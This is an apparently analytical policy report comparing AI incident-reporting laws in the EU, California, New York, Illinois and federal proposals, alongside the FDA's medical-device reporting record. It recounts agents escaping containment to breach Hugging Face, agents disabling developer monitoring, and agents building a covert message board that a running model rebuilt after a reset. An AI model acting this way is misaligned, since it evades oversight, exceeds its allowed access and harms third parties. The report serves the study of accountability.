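OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an automated assessment in a database of AI incidents, leaned towards the first tier by treating the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as a disruption. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view, and the Act requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible.

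The last tier could apply if the agents took personal data, because EU law protects privacy as a fundamental right. The OECD entry states that no customer data was stolen, and Hardwareluxx reported that customers' models and datasets were unaffected. Therefore, only the five-day tier clearly fits.

OpenAI appears to have met it. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. If the official was referring to that announcement, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of the attribution. The date of its formal report is not public.

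Under California's law, the same facts leave room to dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether they made a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither question matters under the Code. OpenAI had two fairly good arguments for not reporting, the narrow reading of Article 3(49) and the exemption for testing, but it reported anyway. Its report doesn't prove that the law required one.

The EU's rules are not wider in every respect, as a few kinds of event show.

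| Event | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and nobody is hurt | Reportable within 5 days if the breach is serious | Not reportable, on Cal OES's reading |
| A model copies out its own weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable within 5 days if the breach is serious | Only if it deceives its developer in the way the act describes |
| One user dies after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Reportable within 10 days | Only if the developer lost control of the model or someone had compromised its weights |
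| Agents disable their developer's monitoring, with no effect outside the company | No tier clearly applies | Possibly reportable as deception |

The last row resembles what OpenAI disclosed in October about agents it was using internally. The Code discusses deception and the evasion of oversight as risks, but has no reporting tier for a model that deceives its developer without causing harm. California's definition is wider only for this kind of warning, at least on paper.

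Neither the EU nor California requires a separate report of a near miss. Küsters, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff in August, describes how the agents had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board before the attack. OpenAI found the board, reset it and closed the security holes that had made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the agents then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI therefore had a warning that would have interested a regulator before any serious incident had happened. Under the Code, the message board would have appeared only as background in the final report on the breach.

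### What the companies reported

No other formal report by a major American developer about a 2026 incident is public. In early September, while answering questions about the German wiki, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but he would not say when it had arrived. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) presented this as a report about the wiki. Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office of the wiki incident. Regnier was probably referring to the Hugging Face report, which would make his statement consistent with Euractiv's account.

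A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed nothing about RubyGems. Outside researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the repository in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. But signatories must report reasonable suspicions, so OpenAI's inability to confirm the attack does not fully justify filing nothing. A better defence would be that a failed attempt is not a "serious cybersecurity breach".

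If the incident was reportable, and OpenAI first learned of its agents' role from the researchers, the five-day reporting period ended on 16 September. Euractiv published its article two days later. Because the Hugging Face breach was the most serious known case, Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The wiki and RubyGems cases may not have been serious, and if only one of the three known incidents qualified, an honest company would file only one report.

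Anthropic briefed the Commission about its first three breaches before announcing them on 30 July, but it is not known whether it sent a formal report. It had found the breaches on 23 and 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 28 or 29 July, and the briefing was at most a day or two late. It is not publicly known whether Google or Meta reported their cases to the AI Office.

### The Commission's questions

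The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers about the security of their models, independent evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and also asked them about copyright. The listed subjects did not include incident reporting, but the answers on monitoring should show how well each company can detect an incident.

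The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to the summary in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin had not independently verified the report.

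If Euronews is right, this is the closest thing yet to evidence of thin reporting in AI, but the link is weak because the inadequate documents may have been background material rather than incident reports. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. It can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information, and if the answers are still inadequate, it can evaluate the models itself. None of the three state laws gives the agency that receives incident reports a comparable power to test a developer's models.

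The Commission has given companies less help with deciding what to report. In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents and a reporting template, but the draft covers only high-risk systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* discusses a separate template for models with systemic risk, and notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A template makes reports easier to compare, but companies can't use it to determine whether a failed attack counts as serious or whether an escaped test model is covered. Küsters has asked the Commission to settle whether test models are covered, either in the Code or in guidance on Article 55.

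In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under five laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation but not the AI Act. If an agent stole personal data, its developer could therefore have to report the incident separately to the AI Office and to a data protection authority. Officials would notice differences between the two reports only if they compared them.

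### Whether the wider rules bring in more reports

The main evidence for the European approach is the Hugging Face breach. The Commission learned of it almost immediately and had received a formal report by September, while legislators in California were still trying to find out whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The US states can't count on seeing the European report, because the Act requires the AI Office to keep such information confidential.

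The EU's penalties also give companies more reason to report than California's do. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million. If the chance of being found out and held liable is 15%, as in the earlier California example, the expected fine for staying silent is €45 million, compared with $150,000 in California. The company would expect to save money by staying silent only if reporting cost more than €45 million.

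However, OpenAI informed the Commission in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The breach was already public and OpenAI was about to admit its role, which would have encouraged a report under almost any law. This case is therefore weak evidence that the wider definition prompted OpenAI to report. A report about an incident that nobody outside the company knew of would be much stronger evidence, but no such report has become public.

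The opposing concern is that companies help decide what the rules mean. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses in enforcement, because providers still partly set the criteria for safety and compliance. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' safety decisions visible without dictating them. For incidents, this could mean asking a company to record why it decided that an event was not serious. The AI Office could then examine that decision even if the company had not reported the event.

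The definition's flexible wording matters most for smaller incidents. The Hugging Face breach was serious by any ordinary standard, and OpenAI reported it. The RubyGems case is a better test of how far a company can narrow the definition. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI did not report that case, but has not said publicly whether it should have.

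## Reporting to a federal agency in place of the state

The deemed-compliance clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws may one day let a developer satisfy all three states with a single report to a federal agency. No state appears to have designated a federal rule as equivalent so far, so no developer can have used the clauses to report less. For now, the only evidence of how the clauses would affect reporting is their wording and that of the federal rules that might qualify.

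### How California's clause works

Section 22757.13 of California's business code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The act expressly allows a document to qualify even if it does not require any reports to California.

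A developer that wants to use the designated rule declares its intent to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it also violates California law. The arrangement lasts until the developer revokes its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

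A developer that declares for the federal route therefore gives up California's ordinary 15-day deadline. If the designated federal rule has a 72-hour deadline and the developer reports on the fifth day, the report is late under both federal and state law, even though it would have been on time under the 15-day rule.

The clause replaces only the duties in the section on incident reporting. A large developer must still send Cal OES its regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, because that duty is in a different section.

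The act does not require advance notice of a declaration or a minimum time on the federal route. A developer could therefore declare after an incident, while the 15 days are still running. It would gain little if the federal rule covered the same event with a shorter deadline, since that deadline might already have passed. But if the federal definition excluded the event, a late declaration could remove any duty to report it.

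### New York and Illinois

New York's clause works much the same way. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer tells the state office that it intends to use the federal route, gets credit to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates the RAISE Act if it doesn't. New York also appears to require these developers to send the office copies of their federal reports. New York's officials could then read those reports, while California's might know only that a developer had chosen to report federally.

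Illinois gives its agency less discretion than California does. Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois emergency management agency must designate any federal document that qualifies, after consulting the Attorney General, and must do so on its website. California's agency "may" designate one, but only by regulation. A website notice is quicker to post and withdraw, but it probably gives the public less chance to object beforehand. The Illinois process also covers federal rules on risk mitigation and outside audits.

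These differences could keep a single federal report from replacing separate state reports. If Illinois designated a federal rule in its first month and California took a year to write its regulation, a developer would still have to file a separate report with California during that year.

Cal OES has had the power to designate a rule since January 2026, but New York's act is not yet in force, and the incident section of Illinois's act probably isn't either. The states have also had little to designate, because Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier AI. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes the Illinois clause as applying to federal requirements "should they be enacted".

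### How the federal route could lower the duty

California's SB 53 includes no method for comparing its requirements with a federal rule that is stricter on one point and weaker on another. Suppose ten events a year are reportable under SB 53, and a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline covers only seven of them. The federal government would hear about those seven sooner than California would have, but no authority would hear about the other three. An official who looked mainly at the deadline might still call the federal rule stricter.

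The act's wording gives some protection against this. The comparison is between standards for "critical safety incident reporting", and the act defines a critical safety incident. A federal rule that omits the deception category sets no standard for reporting deception, so Cal OES should refuse to designate it. But "substantially" leaves room for judgement, and Cal OES interpreted the state definition narrowly after the Hugging Face breach. Cal OES must also adopt a regulation to make the designation, which is a further safeguard because California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments first.

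If Cal OES designated the weaker rule anyway, whether developers still had to report the three missing events to the state would depend on the phrase "to the extent that". A developer could argue that because federal law required nothing for those events, it had met the federal standard in full and so had complied with California's section. The state could answer that a developer gets credit only for duties the federal rule contains. The wording favors the developer's reading, though the state's is closer to the section's purpose. No court has decided the question, so it would be safer for Cal OES to settle it in its regulation.

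Guidance documents carry a different risk, because a federal agency can weaken its guidance without a vote in Congress, perhaps at the industry's request, and that would weaken the California duty as well. Cal OES could even designate voluntary guidance, since the clause covers documents that merely state standards. A developer that had declared that it would follow voluntary guidance would then have to do so, because falling short would violate state law.

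Cal OES must revoke a designation when the federal document no longer meets the conditions, so it would have to monitor the document for changes. The act sets no deadline for revocation, and developers keep their protection until Cal OES acts. If a federal agency removed loss of control from its guidance in March and Cal OES revoked the designation in September, developers on the federal route could argue that they had no duty to report loss-of-control incidents to anyone during those six months.

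California's text doesn't ensure that the state sees reports made to a federal agency. The Attorney General could still sue a developer for missing the federal standard, but might not have seen the report or any sign that one was due. Cal OES's public annual summary would also omit incidents reported only to a federal agency, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. California could adopt New York's requirement for copies, which is a simple remedy if it works as it appears to.

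### The federal cyber-incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the most obvious existing candidate for designation. It requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

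These duties begin only once CISA has finished a detailed rule, which is overdue. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the original deadline as autumn 2025. CISA held further public meetings in June 2026, and in early September Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the rule "may finally be taking shape". It was still unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

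A finished rule would easily pass California's test on timing, since 72 hours is much shorter than 15 days, but it would do badly on the rest. It is meant to help the government defend infrastructure against hackers, not to address catastrophic risk from AI models. It also applies only to covered entities in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*. Information technology is one of those sectors, so the largest AI developers could well be covered, but training a frontier model would not by itself make a company subject to the rule.

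The biggest mismatch is over who must report. Under CIRCIA, companies report incidents in which they are the victims. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face might have owed CISA a report if the rule had been in force and covered the company, but OpenAI probably would not have owed one for this attack.

The table compares the two laws. The CIRCIA column assumes that the developer is a covered entity, and the final rule could change some of the answers.

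| Event | SB 53 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model, which injures someone | Reportable | Not reportable unless the event is also a cyber incident affecting the developer |
| A model deceives its developer and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Reportable | Not reportable on that ground |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Reportable | Not reportable |
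| A developer's agents break into another company and nobody is hurt | Not reportable, on Cal OES's reading | The victim may have to report, but probably not the developer |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Probably reportable |
| Criminals lock a developer's payroll system and the developer pays a ransom | Not reportable | Reportable, with the payment due within 24 hours |

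CIRCIA would therefore exclude most of what SB 53 covers and include ordinary cybersecurity incidents that Cal OES has said it does not want. Cal OES could not reasonably call the two sets of standards substantially equivalent. A developer that sent CISA a report about stolen weights would still have to report to California if the theft had led to an injury.

CIRCIA's exception for duplicate reports is stricter than California's. A company can skip the report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time, but only if CISA and that agency have an agreement and a working system for sharing the reports. This ensures that CISA gets the information whichever agency the company reports to. California's clause lets a company report to a federal agency instead of the state without ensuring that the state receives the information.

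### The FRONTIER Act as a federal route

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a closer match for the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred.

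The bill's definition has the same four categories as the state laws, but two of them are wider. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control would both be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The deception category keeps all the conditions it has in the state laws. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control, though OpenAI could have disputed this because the bill doesn't define the phrase.

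The penalties are also heavier. All frontier developers, not just large ones, would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A report 30 days overdue could cost a developer up to $30 million. At the 15% chance of liability from the earlier California example, the expected penalty would be $4.5 million, compared with $150,000 in California.

The Under Secretary could demand more detail than California's form requires, which would make very thin reports harder to defend. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations. Cal OES would have no right of its own to receive them.

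If Congress passed these reporting provisions and left the state laws alone, the bill would be a strong candidate for designation because its definition, deadline and purpose would meet California's test. A developer would have to file the federal report anyway, so declaring that it would use the federal route would spare it the state report without reducing what it had to disclose.

The equivalence might not last, however. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it, and raising it would release some developers from the federal duty. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so Cal OES would have about six months to revoke or revise its designation. That is more warning than it would get from a rewritten guidance document.

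### When Congress removes the state duty

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. This is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets.

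A state that grants deemed compliance keeps control of the reporting duty, because it can withdraw the grant and can punish a developer that fails the federal standard. Under preemption, Congress removes the state duty, and neither the state nor the developer has a choice. A developer that benefits from preemption isn't forum shopping, because only one forum is left, though the developer may have lobbied for preemption.

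Because Section 9 uses the word "new", California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 were not new when Congress acted, and that the section would bar only later additions. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a court would start with the text.

The bar on state reporting requirements would also cover more events than the federal duty that would replace them. States could not require developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation" or other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, even though developers would not have to report some of those events to the Under Secretary. A state therefore could not adopt Arnold and Llerena's proposal to make safety failures reportable, even where federal law did not require developers to report them.

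The bill would preserve generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still bring lawsuits like the one it filed against OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. But it might not be able to use the unfair competition law to enforce SB 53's reporting duty indirectly.

The bill could also leave developers with nowhere to file a mandatory report for up to six months. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel, but Section 9 has no delayed starting date and could displace the state laws on the day of enactment. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

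On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

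Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem that, under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. California's present reporting rule would probably count as less protective than the July version of the bill, since its definition is narrower and its deadline longer. If California cut its deadline to 48 hours but kept its harm requirements, its rule would be faster than the bill's but still cover less. A developer would then have an interest in arguing that the state law was weaker overall. Comparing the laws one provision at a time would leave little room for that argument, but the developer could end up with a federal definition and a state deadline for the same event.

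None of this is close to becoming law. The bill went to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI laws as uncertain because a Republican remains president.

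The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, combined incident-reporting duties with a three-year preemption clause, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that a separate AI Incident Reporting Act, which has one Republican sponsor, has been in a House committee since 25 June.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already preempt some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disputes that either the president or the commission has this power. Neither action removes a developer's duty to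 report under SB 53, so a developer that stopped reporting because of them would be relying on a future court ruling in its favor.

### One report or four

The industry's argument for a single federal rule is partly practical. From January, a developer covered by all three state laws will owe four filings for one incident, because Illinois requires two. It may also owe reports to the EU and, once CIRCIA's rule is finished, to CISA. Each filing takes time from staff who are still containing the incident. Obernolte and Trahan accepted the broad point. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents their bill as a uniform standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations".

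Companies make the same complaint about cyber incidents. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* describes objections that CISA had done too little to align its proposed rule with existing ones, and that its definition would bring in too many reports of minor events. The second objection matters to officials too, since they may overlook serious incidents among so many reports.

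Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, described the aim as "a harmonized national approach" at a debate in December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports Schruers's concern that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That concern barely applies here, because these laws cover only companies that train models on an enormous scale. His association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed faster adoption of AI, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a duplicate incident report.

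The burden is currently small for incident reports, since one short report can serve all three states. The case for harmonisation would be stronger if the states' rules diverged, as they will if California widens its definition and the others don't. Deemed compliance could remove most of the duplication without preemption, provided the federal rule was strong enough to qualify.

Critics of preemption worry that a weak federal rule would become the most that any government could require. Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the June draft would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. In the same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's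 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah whose own bill would have required reports within 15 days. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December debate. At the same debate, Alan Butler of EPIC argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in national law.

The critics' objection applies only partly to the FRONTIER Act. The Act defines incidents more broadly than any state does, so it would raise the standard when it took effect. Its ceiling on state rules would matter later. California began reconsidering its definition within months of the Hugging Face breach, but under the July version of Section 9, a state that found a similar gap in the federal definition would probably have to wait for Congress to fix it.

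The bill also omits the whistleblower protection that was in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, points out that any member of the public could use the confidential reporting channel, including a developer's own staff, but that the bill would not stop the developer from firing employees who used it. California's protection, which covers only some employees, might survive because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas that Section 9 names.

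## Medical devices: deaths filed under other categories and reports filed in summary

American makers of medical devices have reported accidents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades, and the FDA publishes most of the reports. This lets outsiders check how companies classify an event and how long they take to report it, which nobody outside government can yet do for AI developers. Researchers have found deaths filed as malfunctions and hundreds of thousands of late reports. Journalists also found that a lighter reporting route, created by the FDA itself, kept doctors from seeing millions of incidents.

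### How device makers report

A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could injure someone. It normally has 30 days after learning of the event. The limit drops to five working days when action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

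The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Whoever files a report chooses a category and describes the event in a narrative. *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* defines the categories. "Death" applies when the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or when the clinical cause of death is unknown. An "injury" is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent it. A "malfunction" is a failure of the device to perform to its specifications. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused harm, and the company may say so in the report.

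The malfunction category includes near misses, which the state AI laws mostly leave out. Malfunction reports made up almost two-thirds of manufacturers' reports between September 2019 and December 2022.

The 30-day limit is long by international standards. European device makers have 10 days to report a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. The EU's Code of Practice for AI uses the same two deadlines.

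### Deaths in the wrong category

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, looked for reports that described a patient's death but were not filed in the death category. They used a language-processing program to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" and "patient expired". It flagged 290,141 reports, of which 151,145 were already in the death category.

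The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 flagged reports from the other categories. In 23% of them, the narrative said that the patient had died. Applied to all the flagged reports outside the death category, that share gives about 31,552 deaths filed as something else. If every report in the death category did involve a death, the share of deaths in the wrong category is

31,552 ÷ (151,145 + 31,552) ≈ 17%

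ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds* states that 23% of reports about dead patients were in other categories, but the correct figure is 17%.

A text search can miss deaths because it finds only reports that use one of its phrases. It would not count a report if the narrative left the death out or the company never learned of it. But the search also finds deaths that may not belong in the death category. The FDA says a report belongs there only if whoever filed it believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. A patient with a failing heart can die of heart failure the week after a pump alarm malfunctions, and the narrative may mention both. The FDA told journalists that many of the disputed reports concerned high-risk devices, which doctors often use in people who are already very ill.

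That objection probably applies to some of the 31,552 cases. It is less convincing where the cause of death was unknown, because Lalani and colleagues read the rules as requiring the death category in those cases too. An earlier study of two heart devices found a similar pattern. For one of them, Abbott's MitraClip, companies had filed 97 of 392 deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions, according to MassDevice's *Abbott, Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths*.

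The category affects who reads the report. Lalani and colleagues wrote that the FDA routinely reviews every death report but not every injury or malfunction report. The agency told MedTech Dive that it reviews every report. It received about 150,000 a month in 2021, so it is hard to believe that each one got the same attention.

None of this establishes that companies misfiled deaths on purpose. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports and have an obvious interest in a low death count, but a company trying to hide a death would have had good reason to leave it out of the narrative of a public report. A company might have described the death there and relied on officials not to read it, but a careless clerk would leave the same record. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also describes the opposite mistake, in which two reports about a blood glucose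 monitor were in the death category even though both said the death had nothing to do with the device.

Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, is a more suspicious case than the misfiled deaths. Between 2002 and 2013, about 32,000 women reported problems to the manufacturer, while the FDA received 1,023 reports, according to figures MedTech Dive took from the study. Many complaints may not have met the reporting standard, but a very large number would have to be trivial to explain the gap.

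### Late reports

Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues measured lateness in a paper published by the *BMJ* in March 2025. They took 4,432,548 initial reports from 3,028 manufacturers and compared the date on which each company said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

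- 71% arrived within 30 days
- 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days
- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days
- 15.5% had a missing or invalid date

BMJ Group's own figures show that about 600,000 reports were late and that the timing of some 685,000 more is unknown. Its opening line wrongly counts both groups as late when it says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. If the companies dated the other reports honestly, between 13.5% and 29% of all reports were late.

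The share known to be late differs by type of event.

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

Reports of deaths were late about half as often as reports of malfunctions, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were mainly delaying their most damaging news. This suggests that companies handle serious cases first, or that they fear the consequences of reporting a death late. Among reports with usable dates, though, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk devices.

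Becton Dickinson (BD) filed 25.2% of all the late reports, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The other 3,025 manufacturers together filed less than half, which suggests that most companies can meet the deadline.

A BD spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company's share, roughly 151,000 reports, came from a review of two million service records going back to 2018, not from customer complaints it had held back. BD connected the review with an inspection in March 2020. If this account is right, BD looks like the worst offender partly because it searched its old files and reported what it found, while a company that never searched would have a cleaner record. Anthropic's search of its old test sessions created the same difficulty in comparing AI developers.

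Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, 7% of the total, and its manufacturer sent all of them in the month it recalled the device. On-time reports about the same monitor had been arriving steadily until then. The company may have held the damaging reports until the recall made them impossible to hide, or staff preparing the recall may have searched old complaints and found events that nobody had recognised as reportable. Everhart acknowledged that the bunching might not be nefarious, according to Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

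Everhart and colleagues say that they could not determine motives. They also could not detect a manufacturer that recorded learning of a failure later than it did, because manufacturers supply that date themselves. If a manufacturer learned of a failure in January, wrote down 1 June and reported it on 20 June, the report would count as on time. The study applied a 30-day deadline to every report, so an urgent report that was due in five working days but took three weeks would also count as on time.

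Evidence of intent has come from people with access to a company's internal information. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA. Philips recalled more than 15 million of the machines in 2021. Two patients died after treatment with a blood filter made by ExThera Medical. The company's former chief regulatory officer pleaded guilty to failing to report adverse events, and ExThera agreed to pay $6.45 million, according to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letters*.

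### The Alternative Summary Reporting programme

The FDA began letting some manufacturers report outside the public database because it could not keep up with the reports it received. After scandals over under-reporting, Congress had exposed device companies to criminal penalties, and the FDA began receiving thousands of reports a month, with about 15 staff to review them. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler said many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He took a proposal to the agency's lawyers and to the manufacturers.

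Under the resulting Alternative Summary Reporting programme, a manufacturer could ask for an exemption covering well-understood problems with a particular device. Instead of individual public reports, it sent the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could scan for new problems or sudden increases. Manufacturers still had to report deaths to MAUDE, except in certain cases involving older heart valves. Kessler dated the launch to 2000, while *FDA to halt program that hid medical device safety flaws*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives 1997.

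At first the programme covered only a few devices, and the FDA published a list of them. It later grew to about 100 devices, and the agency stopped publishing the list. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

In March 2019, KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. One example was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue during an operation and can cause severe bleeding if it fails. In 2016 the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the programme. A surgeon checking MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the total. One surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, searched it after a stapler jammed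 during an appendix operation and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

The exemption also had commercial value. A former device-company manager told KFF Health News that sales staff could show doctors a printout of only the public reports. Medtronic filed stapler reports under the exemption until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other large manufacturer, said it had never done so.

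Other exemptions let companies combine injuries alleged in lawsuits, or deaths recorded in medical registries, into a single filing. One such filing covered 347 deaths. In February 2019, FDA officials showed an advisory panel 476 adverse events from 2017 involving a type of pelvic mesh. They did not mention nearly 12,000 injury reports that eight mesh manufacturers had filed that year under the lawsuit exemption, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. The agency said these summary reports had too little detail to help the panel.

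The FDA had started winding the programme down in 2017, when it revoked many exemptions and required companies that still had one to file public summaries. It still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the hidden channel in the first nine months of 2018. KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA* reports that after the 2019 investigation, the FDA's commissioner at first said he had no immediate plans to release the old reports. By May the agency had announced the programme's end, and in June it published records of 5.7 million incidents.

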